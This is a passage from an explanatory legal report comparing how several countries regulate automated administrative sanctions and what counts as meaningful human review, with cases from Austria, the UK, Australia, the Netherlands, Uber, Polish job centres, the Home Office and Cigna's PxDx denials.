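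People have an unusually strong remedy against ordinary administrative decisions made this way. An objection made within two weeks cancels the decision, and the authority may not use a program to make the new one. The objector doesn't have to give reasons, according to Heute's *KI statt Beamte*. The authority can also cancel or change an automated decision on its own initiative within two months.

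The bill excludes this objection procedure from administrative penal cases. It allows full automation for two kinds of summary penalty, which people can refuse in other ways. A penalty order goes to a named person, who has two weeks to object. If she objects, the order lapses and ordinary proceedings begin, unless she contests only the amount or the costs.

An "anonymous order" goes to someone who probably knows who committed a minor offence, such as the owner of a car. Nobody can appeal against it, but it lapses if payment of the fine doesn't arrive within four weeks. The authority then has to clarify the facts and look for the offender. If someone pays on time, the authority must stop looking. A driver who thinks the camera was wrong can therefore get an official to consider the case by not paying, but she risks a higher fine in the ordinary proceedings.

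Opposition parties voted against the reform. In committee, they had wanted changes but hadn't rejected it in principle, according to APA-OTS's *KI in der Verwaltung* (2026). The Austrian bar association, ÖRAK, objected to an earlier draft because it attributed automated decisions only to "the authority", and argued that a human must have final responsibility. In its open letter *Digitalisierung mit Verantwortung*, the digital rights group epicenter.works accepted full automation for clearly defined, low-risk and rule-based mass procedures, but complained that the reform didn't adequately address how differently large language models work. The bill does leave a gap here. Its requirement that a system be sufficiently traceable might exclude such models, but it doesn't name any kind of software that authorities may not use.

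### When the statute gives the power to a person

British tax law used to give many powers to "an officer". In *Khan Properties v HMRC* (2017), a company appealed against a penalty for a late tax return. The statute allowed an officer to determine the penalty, but HMRC's computer had issued it automatically. The First-tier Tribunal cancelled the penalty because it found that no officer had determined it.

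The argument was about who had acted, not whether the return was late or the amount correct, and it threatened a great many other penalties issued the same way. First-tier decisions don't bind other tribunals, however, and in 2019 the Upper Tribunal took a more lenient view of computer-issued notices in a related dispute.

Parliament then settled the matter in section 103 of the Finance Act 2020, which lets HMRC do anything that a tax law allows one of its officers to do, "whether by means involving the use of a computer or otherwise". The section is treated as always having been in force, so it also validated old penalties. This meant the state did not have to refund correct penalties over a formality, but it also took away an argument taxpayers had when HMRC penalised them. Parliament did not require HMRC to test the software or have a person look at unusual cases.

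In the Australian case *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), the tax office had sent Mr Pintarich a letter stating that he could clear his debt, including interest, by paying about A$839,000. After he paid, the office demanded more interest and explained that the letter was a mistake. An official had entered details into a system that generated letters from a template, but he had not decided to waive the remaining interest.

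Two of the three judges in the Full Federal Court held that the letter wasn't a decision. In their view, a decision normally requires somebody to reach a conclusion through a mental process and then express it, and nobody had reached the conclusion in the letter. Justice Kerr disagreed. He thought the legal idea of a decision had to change as agencies automated their work, and that people should be able to rely on what an agency tells them.

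If the majority's test applied to every statute, a penalty issued by a program might not be a decision. That could help someone trying to avoid the penalty, but it could also leave her unsure what to appeal against. The test also lets an agency disown an automated letter that favours the recipient, as happened in Pintarich.

Austria's Constitutional Court had answered a similar question the other way in 1987, in a case that partly concerned penalty orders. It held that the constitution doesn't require an administrative decision to be traceable to a particular person's thinking. But the authority named on the decision must actually have caused it and must have a determining influence over the automated process. The 2026 bill repeats the requirement of determining influence almost word for word. The Austrian test depends on who controls the system, so an authority can meet it without pretending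 that somebody thought about each case.

Australian statutes usually avoid the *Pintarich* problem with deeming provisions. Section 6A of the Social Security (Administration) Act 1999, for example, lets the department head arrange for computer programs to make decisions and treats those decisions as the department head's own. Such a provision determines who made the decision but not whether it was lawful, as the benefit cancellations under the TCF show.

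Deeming provisions are scattered across Australian law and differ in their safeguards. The Royal Commission into Robodebt recommended a consistent legal framework, and the Attorney-General's Department began consulting on one in November 2024.

### Duties that grow with the possible harm

Canada's federal Directive on Automated Decision-Making, in force since 2019, covers software that makes administrative decisions or helps officials make them. A department must complete a questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, which assigns the system to one of four levels based on how much harm it could do. The levels range from I, for effects that are small, brief and reversible, to IV, for effects that are very serious and irreversible.

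At levels I and II, a program may decide without direct human involvement. At levels III and IV, people must intervene at set points and make the final decision. Requirements for explanations and outside review also become stricter as the level rises.

This approach avoids treating a small parking charge like the loss of a family's income. But the level applies to the whole system, even though a penalty that is trivial for most people may be serious for someone with no savings. Departments also fill in the questionnaire themselves, so a department that wants full automation has a reason to describe the effects as moderate. The directive is binding government policy rather than a statute, so it doesn't show that Parliament approved each use.

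### Can a program exercise discretion?

German law rules out fully automated discretion under its general code, and Austrian law doesn't. The case for the German position can be set out in five steps:

1. A law that gives an official discretion requires her to consider the circumstances of the individual case.
2. Those circumstances may include facts that nobody foresaw.
3. A program responds only to facts that it has a way of receiving, and in ways fixed before the case arose.
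4. A program therefore can't consider every circumstance that the law makes relevant.
5. A sanction that the program issues alone is made without a proper exercise of discretion, so it is unlawful.

The reply is that officials often exercise discretion in advance. The Austrian government argued this in Parlament Österreich's *Erläuterungen*, the notes to an earlier draft from March 2026. According to the notes, discretion doesn't automatically rule out full automation. They cite legal scholars who think a program can apply discretion where the administration has already set out how to exercise it, for example in a regulation or an internal decree. For decisions with a simple structure, the authority could work out the typical cases beforehand and program the answers.

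This reply is an objection to the first step. A tax office with 50 officials probably already has guidelines on excuses, so that Marta's penalty doesn't depend on who opens her file. An official who follows them doesn't weigh everything from scratch, yet courts generally accept the resulting decision. If the office writes the same guidelines into a program, it has still made the choice, but earlier and for everyone at once.

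English law accepts much of this but adds a condition. In *British Oxygen v Minister of Technology* (1970), the House of Lords held that a public body may apply a policy so precise that it amounts to a rule, as long as it remains willing to listen to anyone with something new to say. A program can apply the policy, but the public body meets this condition only if people can raise something unexpected and have their cases sent to a person.

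The first step of the argument is therefore too strong, but the second and third still hold. Choosing in advance can be a lawful use of discretion in cases the authority foresaw. In other cases, people must have a way to reach an official, and it matters whether they can do so before the sanction takes effect.

The reply also holds only if someone made the choice. According to the March notes, an official can approve a rule-based system's results by approving the program, because each input leads to a predetermined output. The notes express doubt that this works as readily for machine learning. If a model learns from 200,000 past penalties that officials tended to excuse people in certain districts, it will apply a policy that the head of the tax office never adopted and might find unacceptable.

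### Marta's hospital letter

The head of Marta's tax office can easily decide in advance how to use the discretion that the word "may" gives, either by charging everyone who has no excuse or by letting people off the first time in five years. A program can apply either policy.

Settling what counts as a reasonable excuse is harder. Suppose the tax office decides that a hospital stay counts if it covers at least three of the seven days before the deadline and the taxpayer files within 14 days of leaving. Marta was in hospital from 25 March to 7 April and filed on 9 April, so she meets the rule. But the office has no hospital records, and a program that compares only filing dates will still penalise her. The office has to ask her for a reason before it issues the penalty, then either trust her answer or have someone check the letter.

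Her neighbour Jonas spent the same fortnight caring for his dying father. The office's rule doesn't mention this, and a program that accepts only listed excuses would penalise him. Adding a rule next year wouldn't help Jonas now, and there will always be a taxpayer with a reason that isn't on the list.

A better system would ask every late filer for an explanation. The program would charge those who gave none, excuse those who clearly met a published rule and send everyone else to an official. If 300,000 people filed late and 30,000 gave a reason outside the rules, officials would have to consider only those 30,000 cases. Finland's split between the official's assessment and the program's decision comes close to this design. Some taxpayers with good excuses would still not respond, so they would need a way to raise the excuse later.

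British law leaves the excuse mainly to that later stage. Under Schedule 55 to the Finance Act 2009, which contains the £100 late-filing penalty, HMRC must assess any penalty for which someone is liable, and the taxpayer must show a reasonable excuse. This makes the first decision easy to automate, but someone like Jonas receives a penalty he doesn't owe and must then contest it.

The table applies each country's rules to Marta's invented penalty. It sets aside special tax rules except in the UK.

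| Country | What a program may decide alone | Main safeguard | Marta's penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | Cases that a specific law permits, without discretion or a margin of assessment | The authority must consider relevant facts she supplies | Not allowed while the office "may" charge her |
| Finland | Cases without case-by-case judgment, under rules set in advance | Free reconsideration by a person | Allowed once an official has assessed her excuse |
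| France | Decisions under criteria set in advance, without software that revises its own rules unchecked | No fully automated decision on an administrative appeal | Possible if the office has fixed and can explain its criteria, but not if it processes her health data |
| Sweden | Decisions in general | Duties to investigate and give reasons | Possible, if the office looks into excuses |
| Spain | Acts for which the authority has named the responsible bodies | An inspector examines disputed labour cases | Possible in principle |
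| Austria | Suitable matters listed in a regulation, including some with discretion | Her objection cancels the decision, and a person decides again | Possible, subject to the limits on health data |
| UK | Tax penalties that an officer could impose | An appeal based on a reasonable excuse | Allowed, with the hospital letter considered on appeal |
| Australia | Decisions for which a statute provides for computers | Review of whether the decision was lawful | Needs a deeming provision and a lawful use of "may" |
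| Canada | Decisions by systems at impact levels I and II | A person makes the final decision at levels III and IV | Probably allowed, given the small amount |

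## How the law tells real human review from a formality

Adding a human reviewer can take a decision outside Article 22 of the GDPR, but the article doesn't specify how much the reviewer has to do. Regulators and courts have had to decide that, and they have gradually shifted their focus from the reviewer's powers to what she knows and can see.

### Authority, competence and relevant data

The Article 29 Working Party gave the first detailed answer in the same guidelines that discuss speeding fines, finalised in February 2018. The European Data Protection Board endorsed them when the GDPR began to apply that May. Under the guidelines, an organisation can't avoid Article 22 by inventing a human role. A decision is still solely automated if an official routinely applies the software's output without any actual influence on the result. The review must be more than a token gesture. The reviewer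 must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data.

Authority and competence don't always go together. At Marta's tax office, a temporary clerk might know what counts as a reasonable excuse but need a manager's permission to cancel a penalty, and the manager may never have learned the rules on excuses.

In a 2019 post restating the European and British guidance, the ICO wrote that reviewers must "weigh-up" and "interpret" a recommendation. An official who agrees with the software may have met this standard, but only if she considered the reasons against the sanction.

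The 2018 guidelines don't bind courts, and they set no minimum review time or override rate. Under the guidelines, organisations should record how far people are involved in a decision, and at what stage, as part of their data protection impact assessment, the written risk analysis that the GDPR requires for high-risk processing.

### Knowing why the software picked the case

The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, went further in October 2024, after the state secretary responsible for taxes asked whether the government needed new legislation for software that picks out tax returns for manual checks. In its *Advies artikel 22 AVG en geautomatiseerde selectie-instrumenten* (2024), the authority answered that the official handling a return must know how the selection works and understand how it shapes the final decision. Otherwise she can't judge whether the software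 was right to pick that return. The organisation must also be able to account for the process, so that the taxpayer can defend herself in court.

Suppose the software selects Marta's return because her travel costs exceed 30 per cent of her income. An official who knows the reason can check the fuel receipts and consider how far a gardener drives between clients. If the screen shows only "high risk", the official may search the whole return for something wrong or treat the label as evidence.

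Dutch law exempts many public decisions from the ban on full automation, but not decisions based on profiling. A public body therefore needs parliament to pass a specific law before software alone can attach consequences to a risk profile. It doesn't need such a law if the consequences follow only after meaningful human review, a conclusion that the Dutch government repeated in its response to the advice.

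The review also has to come before the automated result significantly affects the person. According to the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, selection for a routine check doesn't normally affect someone significantly, even if it takes up some of her time. But automatically storing the risk label or sharing it for other uses may well have a significant effect. If Marta's label goes straight to the benefits office, a tax official who later studies her receipts carefully has reviewed her return but not the transfer of the label.

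In August 2025 the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens applied these ideas to the Dutch tax office. It wrote in the annexes to a letter, *Bijlagen bij brief van 8 augustus 2025* (2025), that human involvement is meaningful if a person's assessment, rather than the computer's, determines the consequences. The official needs all the data relevant to the decision, including anything the taxpayer could add. She must understand at least in outline how the tool reaches its result, and be able and willing to contradict it. Time pressure or a confusing system can make her decision count as solely automated.

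The tax office was using more than 100 selection tools, the oldest from the mid-1990s. It reported human involvement for over three-quarters of them and none for nearly 15 per cent, and didn't know whether humans were involved in the rest. The authority told the office to find out whether the reported involvement was meaningful. Under the 2018 guidelines, the impact assessment should record the human role, but fewer than 10 per cent of the tools belonged to a process with a completed assessment.

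In its response, the Dutch tax office (Belastingdienst) listed the authority's serious concerns, including that meaningful review after selection was sometimes absent or that the office had not yet been able to demonstrate it. The tools without a reviewer were not necessarily all unlawful, because some of the selections may not have significantly affected anyone.

### The British draft

The British guidance on what counts as meaningful human involvement, the ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), was still a draft in June 2026. The ICO published it for consultation on 31 March and closed the consultation at the end of May. The guidance will also inform a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions, so its wording may matter for a long time.

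According to the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, a companion report on recruitment, the critical question is whether a person can really influence the decision before it takes effect and has the "authority, discretion and competence to alter it". Her involvement isn't meaningful if she applies the software's result without seriously considering whether it was appropriate.

"Discretion" is an awkward word here because some sanctions are mandatory. If the law requires a fixed fine for driving at 62 km/h in a 50 zone, nobody can legally waive it. The sensible reading is that a reviewer must be free to reject the software's proposal when the facts or the law don't support it. If the law says an office "may" impose a sanction, the reviewer must also be free to decide that it isn't warranted.

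The ICO illustrates the test with a hiring manager who sees candidates marked red, amber or green. She has been trained to review every score, but she concentrates on the green candidates and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats those rejections as solely automated, even though she could see the candidates' answers and clicked the button herself.

So one reviewer can make both kinds of decision. An official who studies the files of people with large debts but clicks through the rest without reading them has meaningfully reviewed only the large debts. The example also shows that a training manual is weak evidence of meaningful review. Most employers told the ICO that their tools only supported decisions, but the evidence it saw indicated that the tools were making them. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026), which accompanies the draft guidance, also refers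 to evidence that organisations implement meaningful involvement inconsistently.

### Uber's drivers in court

Uber closed the accounts of several drivers it suspected of fraud, and the drivers asked for their data and an explanation of the software's part in the decisions. Uber replied that its own staff had reviewed the flagged accounts, so the decisions weren't solely automated. A lower court accepted that argument in 2021, and the Amsterdam Court of Appeal examined it in April 2023.

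The appeal court held that Uber had not shown that its employees' role was much more than symbolic. The drivers were therefore entitled to the information that the GDPR requires for automated decisions, although the court found that Uber had already told one of them enough about why the software had flagged him.

The court dealt with Ola, another ride-hailing company, at the same time. The Dutch advice of 2024 uses these rulings to explain when an effect is significant. The companies' decisions reduced drivers' work and income, or involved accusations of misconduct serious enough to lead to a report to the regulator or the loss of a taxi licence.

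Uber's defence failed for lack of proof. The drivers could not know what an employee had looked at before Uber closed their accounts, but Uber could have described the check and who carried it out.

### The fine of €824,990,000

A separate complaint led to the largest penalty so far for automated sanctions. In 2020 a French human rights group, the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, complained to the French data protection authority on behalf of more than 170 Uber drivers. Uber has its European headquarters in Amsterdam, so the Dutch authority investigated. On 21 August 2026 it announced that it had fined Uber €824,990,000 for deactivating drivers' accounts without human involvement between 2018 and 2022, and for not properly informing drivers about these decisions.

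The French authority's summary, *Automated decisions* (CNIL, 2026), refers to a "complete absence of human intervention" in the deactivations. Uber disputed part of this in a statement to Reuters (Sterling, 2026, *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*).

| | The Dutch authority | Uber |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected fraud, such as needless detours | Software suspended accounts temporarily | The suspensions were usually brief, and staff reviewed any permanent deactivation |
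| Low customer ratings | Software suspended accounts and sometimes closed them for good | It never automated permanent deactivations |
| Size of the fine | The infringements were serious | The fine is disproportionate, since low ratings cost only 126 drivers in Europe their accounts in 2021 |

DutchNews' *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers’ rights* (2026) reports a slightly different defence, that Uber "no longer" closes accounts permanently by automated means alone. This suggests that it once did, unless the reporter paraphrased loosely. The Next Web's *Uber is fined 825 million euros over automated driver suspensions* points out that neither side had published the full decision and that an appeal would test the disputed facts. Uber has since appealed, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026). The fine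 was about 1.85 per cent of Uber's worldwide turnover in 2025, against a legal maximum of 4 per cent.

The fine attracted far more attention than the 2023 judgment but does less to clarify when human review is merely nominal. In the 2023 case, Uber pointed to employees who had taken part, and the court had to decide whether they had done enough. The authority found that nobody had taken part in the deactivations it punished. If that finding is upheld on appeal, it will confirm that software alone may not cut off someone's earnings unless a valid exception applies, but it will offer little guidance on cases where staff click "approve" on every suspension.

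In both cases, a private company sanctioned people who worked through its app. The test for the human role also applies to public bodies, because Article 22 uses the same wording for everyone, and the treatment of short suspensions should apply to them too.

Unlike a company, a public body can rarely rely on the contract exception to justify a fully automated decision. It must also comply with administrative law, even when its review satisfies Article 22. The authority calculated the fine from a company's turnover, so the amount is little guide to what an agency would risk.

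### Checking matches among air passengers

The EU Court of Justice has given its most detailed instructions for human reviewers in a case about airline passenger records. Airlines send these records to national units, which compare them with police databases and with criteria set in advance to find people who may be involved in terrorism or serious crime. The EU directive on these records requires a person to review every match individually, "by non-automated means". A Belgian human rights group challenged Belgium's law implementing the directive.

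In its 2022 judgment (C-817/19), the CJEU upheld the directive but interpreted it strictly. It noted that individual review had found at least five out of six people flagged by the automated checks in 2018 and 2019 to be false matches. A system with this error rate can still be of some use if reviewers catch its errors, but with only nominal review it would send the police after the falsely matched people too.

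The court told governments to set clear and precise rules for this work. Reviewers need objective criteria for checking whether a match points to someone who may be involved in serious crime, and whether the automated processing discriminates. The units must keep records so that others can verify that the processing was lawful. If the reviewer and the software disagree, the authorities must prefer the reviewer's result.

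The judgment also bars the units from using self-learning systems that can change their own assessment criteria without human review. The court reasoned in part that people need to understand why a program picked them out in order to challenge it. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens cites the judgment on this right to an effective remedy.

A match usually leads to further investigation, and the ruling interprets a directive on passenger data, so it doesn't bind a benefits office under Article 22. But it offers a model that the general guidance lacks by giving the reviewer written questions to answer. For the British child benefit suspensions, the questions might be "Has the parent earned wages here since the recorded departure?" and "Could the family have returned by a route that leaves no record?" An official who has to answer both will look at more than the travel data.

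### Automation bias in the AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the system's output correctly, and disregard or reverse that output. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

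The Act's list of high-risk uses includes AI that public authorities use to decide whether to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim essential benefits. It also includes AI used to decide whether to end a working relationship, which may cover closing accounts like those of Uber's drivers. But the Act's definition of AI excludes programs that only carry out rules written by people, so it would probably exclude software like that behind Australia's automatic benefit cancellations.

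Article 14 doesn't determine whether a decision is solely automated. An office could buy a system that meets every design requirement and still give its staff so many cases that they accept every proposal. Being aware of a bias also doesn't necessarily protect people from it. The article doesn't yet protect anyone who receives a sanction, because the EU has postponed the high-risk duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as benefits and employment.

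### Three reviewers at a benefits office

In a hypothetical benefits office, software proposes to stop payments to people who seem to have moved abroad. Three officials review the proposals, and each has the formal power to refuse. Els approves a suspension in five seconds. Tom takes 15 minutes but sees only the travel records that the software used. Nadia has time and a complete file, but she has to write a justification if she refuses a suspension and not if she approves one.

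| Reviewer | Tests most likely to catch the problem | Where proof would come from |
|---|---|---|
| Els | The 2018 ban on token gestures; the ICO's requirement of real consideration; the Dutch warning about time pressure | Time-stamped logs, records of which documents she opened, staffing and caseload figures |
| Tom | The duty to consider all relevant data, in the 2018 guidelines and the Dutch letter | Screenshots, access rights, call records, documents that later won objections |
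| Nadia | The Dutch requirement that reviewers be willing to contradict the tool; the ICO's view that they must not fear a penalty for doing so | Workflow rules, time spent per refusal, staff appraisals, override rates before and after the rule began |

Els's review is the easiest to identify as a formality, and it closely resembles that of the ICO's hiring manager. But none of the tests sets a minimum number of seconds. Five may be enough to notice that a travel record belongs to someone with a different date of birth, though not to establish where a family lives. Logs can also understate or overstate the time spent on a case, since Els may have read the file the day before and another official may have left a case open during lunch. A record of which documents she opened is better evidence than the time alone. At five seconds each, though, she would get through 720 cases an hour, which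 is hard to reconcile with real review.

Tom's review is harder to identify as a formality. He has real power and thinks carefully about each case, so he could satisfy a narrow reading of the ICO's critical question. His review is weaker on the condition about relevant data. The travel records show a departure without a return, and studying them longer won't tell him whether the family came home through Dublin. He needs access to payroll data or permission to telephone the parent. An agency might reply that it can't search every database for every claimant, and the meaning of "relevant" is open to argument. But the agency's case weakens if claimants keep winning their objections with payslips whose contents were already in government records.

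The law provides the least basis for judging Nadia's review. Suppose the form for refusing a proposal takes ten minutes, and 12 of the 60 proposals on her desk are doubtful. Refusing all 12 would take her two hours, while approving them would take 12 clicks. No legal test forbids an office to ask for reasons for a refusal, and those reasons can help it correct the software.

The ICO's 2019 advice comes closest to the problem. According to the summary in Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making* (2019), reviewers should be confident they won't suffer for overriding the system, and their decisions may count as solely automated if they routinely agree with its output and can't demonstrate that they genuinely assessed it. A low override rate wouldn't prove that Nadia was failing to assess the output, because the software might usually be right. A sharp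 fall in refusals after the office introduced the form would be much stronger evidence. The office could remove the imbalance by asking for a sentence of reasons for every decision, which would also leave a record of why she approved a suspension.

The claimants cannot see the logs, the screens or the appraisal forms. The GDPR eases this problem by requiring the organisation to demonstrate that it complies, and a data protection authority can demand the records. An office that keeps no record of what its reviewers opened, asked or changed may therefore fail to prove that their review was real, even if they did it well.

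## What the records show about human sign-off under caseload

Logs of what each reviewer opened rarely become public. But anyone who knows how many cases an office handles, and how many people review them, can work out the average time available for each one:

seconds per case = 3,600 × reviewers × yearly review hours per person ÷ cases per year

If ten officials each spend 1,500 hours a year approving penalties, and the software proposes a million a year, they have an average of 54 seconds for each proposal (3,600 × 10 × 1,500 ÷ 1,000,000). To spend five minutes on each, the office would need about 56 officials.

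An office can divide this time unevenly. The same ten officials could spend ten seconds on each of 900,000 simple cases and still have seven and a half minutes for each of the other 100,000. But the office has to know which cases are simple before anyone reads them. The Dutch parking reviewers reportedly judged tens of images a minute, and a car whose driver was unloading looked to them like any other parked car.

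Records from working systems are scarce. Some of the most detailed come from Polish job centres, British immigration enforcement and an American health insurer. In these systems, software proposes something that harms a person and an employee approves it. Most of them are close analogues of sanctions systems rather than strict examples, because the people affected haven't necessarily broken a rule.

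### Polish job centres

Between 2014 and 2019, software in Poland's job centres sorted unemployed people into three "profiles" that determined what help they could apply for. People in the second profile had the widest choice, while those in the third, about 30 per cent of the unemployed, were offered very little. Missed appointments and refused jobs were among the data used to assign a profile, although the profile wasn't a penalty.

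The software took the answers to eight of its 24 questions from existing records. A counsellor asked the other 16 in an interview and chose the answers from a fixed list. The software then calculated a profile, which the counsellor could change. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, in *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, cite labour ministry data from 2015 showing that counsellors changed 0.58 per cent of profiles. Nearly half of the counsellors had changed a profile at least once, so many of them knew how to do it.

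A counsellor who changed a profile had to type a justification. The software also displayed a warning that it recorded all such changes, and the ministry could check them.

The average interview lasted 5.2 minutes in December 2014, and in 2015 most took four minutes or less, which leaves at most 15 seconds for each question. One understaffed office processed 60 to 70 people a day at about seven minutes each, enough to fill a working day. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, an article by the researcher Jedrzej Niklas, reports that staff mostly lacked the time to consider the results in detail, and that they feared trouble with their supervisors if someone later questioned a change.

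But the override rate understates how much the counsellors influenced the result, because they could also influence a profile by choosing different answers, which didn't count as an override. They decided how to phrase the questions and which listed answer came closest to what the person had said. The list of 22 obstacles to finding work didn't include homelessness, for example, so one counsellor entered "too much competition" or a lack of job-seeking skills instead. Another approach was to make sure a homeless person ended up in the third profile whatever the score. The ministry advised counsellors not to show people the questionnaire, so an unemployed person couldn't correct a badly chosen answer.

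The low override rate doesn't seem to reflect confidence in the software. In an official evaluation, 44 per cent of job centres said profiling was useless in their daily work, and 80 per cent wanted the system changed. According to AlgorithmWatch, Poland's Supreme Audit Office found that the system was ineffective and could discriminate. The scoring rules treated women differently from men, and single mothers, disabled people and rural residents were more likely to end up in the third profile.

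The audit is independent evidence that the tool was flawed, but it doesn't show what share of the profiles were wrong. Poland's Constitutional Court ruled against the system in 2018 because parliament, not the government, should have decided what data it used. *Profiling help for an unemployed person* reports that profiling had become a routine procedure by the time Poland abolished it in June 2019.

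### The Home Office's accept and reject buttons

The UK Home Office uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC), which it first piloted in 2016. IPIC searches immigration records and recommends cases for enforcement action, such as returning someone to another country or changing how a person on immigration bail reports to the authorities. It also makes recommendations about denying people access to services and benefits. These most resemble sanctions, though the others are close analogues.

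The campaign group Privacy International obtained redacted training manuals and internal assessments through freedom of information requests, and used them in a complaint to the ICO in August 2025. According to its *Submissions to the Information Commissioner's Office* (2025), every version of IPIC requires an official to accept or reject each recommendation, and some also let the official put it on hold. An official who rejects a recommendation must explain why and make sure that the tool doesn't process the same case for the same recommendation again. Accepting a recommendation requires no explanation.

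This arrangement closely resembles Nadia's at the invented benefits office. Privacy International argues that such features push officials towards accepting the tool's recommendations. That is plausible, but the manuals show how the Home Office designed the work, not what officials did. The disclosed material that Privacy International describes doesn't show how often officials override the tool or how long they spend on each case.

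Lawyers who represent migrants told Privacy International that officials sometimes accept the tool's recommendations without giving reasons. The tool doesn't prompt officials for reasons, so an official who gave none may still have thought about the case, but nobody can check later.

The Home Office could probably calculate an override rate, because IPIC records whether officials accepted or rejected a recommendation. Managers can produce reports covering up to six months of activity, and the department keeps the recommendations for at least five years. But it has withheld much of the material about IPIC, and in November 2024 the ICO decided that the department could keep the remaining redactions in the documents it had released.

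The Home Office maintains that IPIC only directs cases to the right team and doesn't make substantive decisions. If an official later considers the whole file before acting, a quick sign-off at this stage matters less. Privacy International replies that the recommendations themselves concern serious measures such as removal and detention. How much a quick sign-off matters depends on how much the later official relies on the recommendation, and it may differ between versions of the tool.

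A related tool, the Electronic Monitoring Review Tool, shows that caseload isn't always the obstacle. It helped officials decide whether someone on immigration bail should keep wearing an ankle tag or switch to a handheld tracker with a fingerprint scanner. It gave each person a "harm score" and recommended one of the two devices. The tool is another close analogue because the monitoring is a condition of bail.

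The Home Office stated that it carried out 1,768 of these reviews in the twelve weeks from 22 May to 14 August 2023, and that it used the tool in all cases. At five minutes each, the reviews would have taken about 147 hours, or about a month's work for one full-time official, so there should have been enough staff time to make them more than a formality. No published figure shows how often officials rejected the recommendation.

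The department later said it had stopped using the tool in August 2023 because there was too little evidence that it made the work more efficient. But a letter it sent to a law firm in May 2024 still referred to a recommendation from an automated tool.

### Cigna's denials in batches

Many US states require a doctor to review a health insurance claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds. This is a clear case of legally required human sign-off, although a rejected claim isn't a sanction, because the patient hasn't broken a rule.

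The insurer Cigna uses a process called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis", with a list that matches each test or treatment to the diagnoses for which Cigna considers it necessary. Cigna pays claims whose codes match the list and sends the rest to its doctors for denial. In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported from internal documents that Cigna's doctors had denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, at an average of 1.2 seconds each.

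At about 1.2 seconds each, Cigna's 300,000 denials over two months took about 100 hours of doctors' time. At four minutes each, they would have taken 20,000 hours. A doctor who spends 1,500 hours a year on reviews has 250 hours in two months, so Cigna would have needed 80 doctors working only on these denials.

The average may also overstate the attention each claim received. Former employees said that doctors signed the denials in batches without seeing any patient records. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," one former Cigna doctor said. According to the internal figures, one doctor rejected 121,000 claims in two months.

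Proper review would have removed much of the reason for Cigna's system. Former executives said that the usual review by a nurse and a doctor could cost a few hundred dollars per denial, so it had been simpler to pay for cheap tests. In 2014 Cigna considered adding a test of the nervous system to the list, and estimated that this would deny 17,800 more claims a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per denial. At that rate, Cigna would have lost money on the change if each full review had cost $200.

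Cigna (2023) called such reporting inaccurate and described PxDx as a way to pay doctors faster. In a fuller reply, Cigna said it uses the process for about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, and only after the patient has had the treatment. It said most patients pay nothing extra when it denies a claim. Doctors can resubmit a claim with a corrected diagnosis code, or appeal. Cigna also said its medical directors review claims with mismatched codes, but Alan Muney, the former executive whose team built the system, told ProPublica that no doctor or nurse reviewed them.

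Cigna emphasised in its reply that it automatically pays 94 per cent of the claims that go through PxDx. That figure counts the claims the software approved, so it doesn't measure how carefully doctors reviewed the other 6 per cent, the proposed denials left to them. Cigna hasn't published the doctors' override rate, which is the share of those denials they refused to sign.

The option to resubmit a claim also shows what a reviewer could have found. Mismatched codes may mean that the patient didn't need the test, or that someone at the clinic entered the wrong diagnosis. The list doesn't show which, so the reviewer would need to open the patient's file or call the clinic.

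### The court case over PxDx

Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. The US District Court for the Eastern District of California allowed part of the case to continue in its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). Some plaintiffs can argue that Cigna broke its duties under their health plans, which promised that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary. They can also pursue a claim under California's unfair competition law.

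Cigna argued that PxDx complies with California law because its doctors approve or deny the claims. The judge disagreed, reasoning that if the allegations were true, the software was denying the claims, and a doctor who spent 1.2 seconds on each couldn't even oversee the software. Courthouse News reported that he also rejected the idea that it is enough if a medical director "pushes the button".

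The ruling doesn't establish that any of this happened, because at that stage a judge has to assume that the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true. The 1.2 seconds remains an allegation in court. In its formal answer, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm". Whether it is one matters little to the question about the doctors, because a simple comparison of codes can also produce wrong denials.

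Three of the six plaintiffs had no evidence that PxDx had handled their claims. Cigna submitted a statement that it sends a specific letter after every PxDx denial, and that no such letter existed for these three. The court therefore dismissed the parts of their case that concerned PxDx. Their mistake shows how hard it is for outsiders to know how the company reached a decision.

Two plaintiffs were still pursuing the case in August 2026. According to the two sides' *Joint Stipulation* (2026), Cigna had by then handed over nearly 2.1 million pages, and lawyers had begun questioning its staff under oath, partly in coordination with a similar case in Connecticut. The court has set the trial for 30 November 2027. If the documents and testimony become public, they could show what the doctors saw before signing.

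### Targets, easy approval and blame

An employer may measure only a reviewer's speed, even if she wants to be careful. Debby Day, a doctor who reviewed other kinds of claims at Cigna, described such a workplace in *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her* (Rucker and Armstrong, 2024). Nurses rather than software proposed the denials she reviewed, but the doctors approved them in much the same way.

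Cigna sent more than 70 of its doctors a monthly spreadsheet showing how many cases each had handled. It listed a "handle time" for each type of case, such as four minutes for a request to approve treatment in advance. The reporters worked out that a doctor's score was the number of cases multiplied by their handle times and divided by the hours worked. Their formula reproduced 87 per cent of the scores. Cigna said the formula might be inaccurate but didn't explain why.

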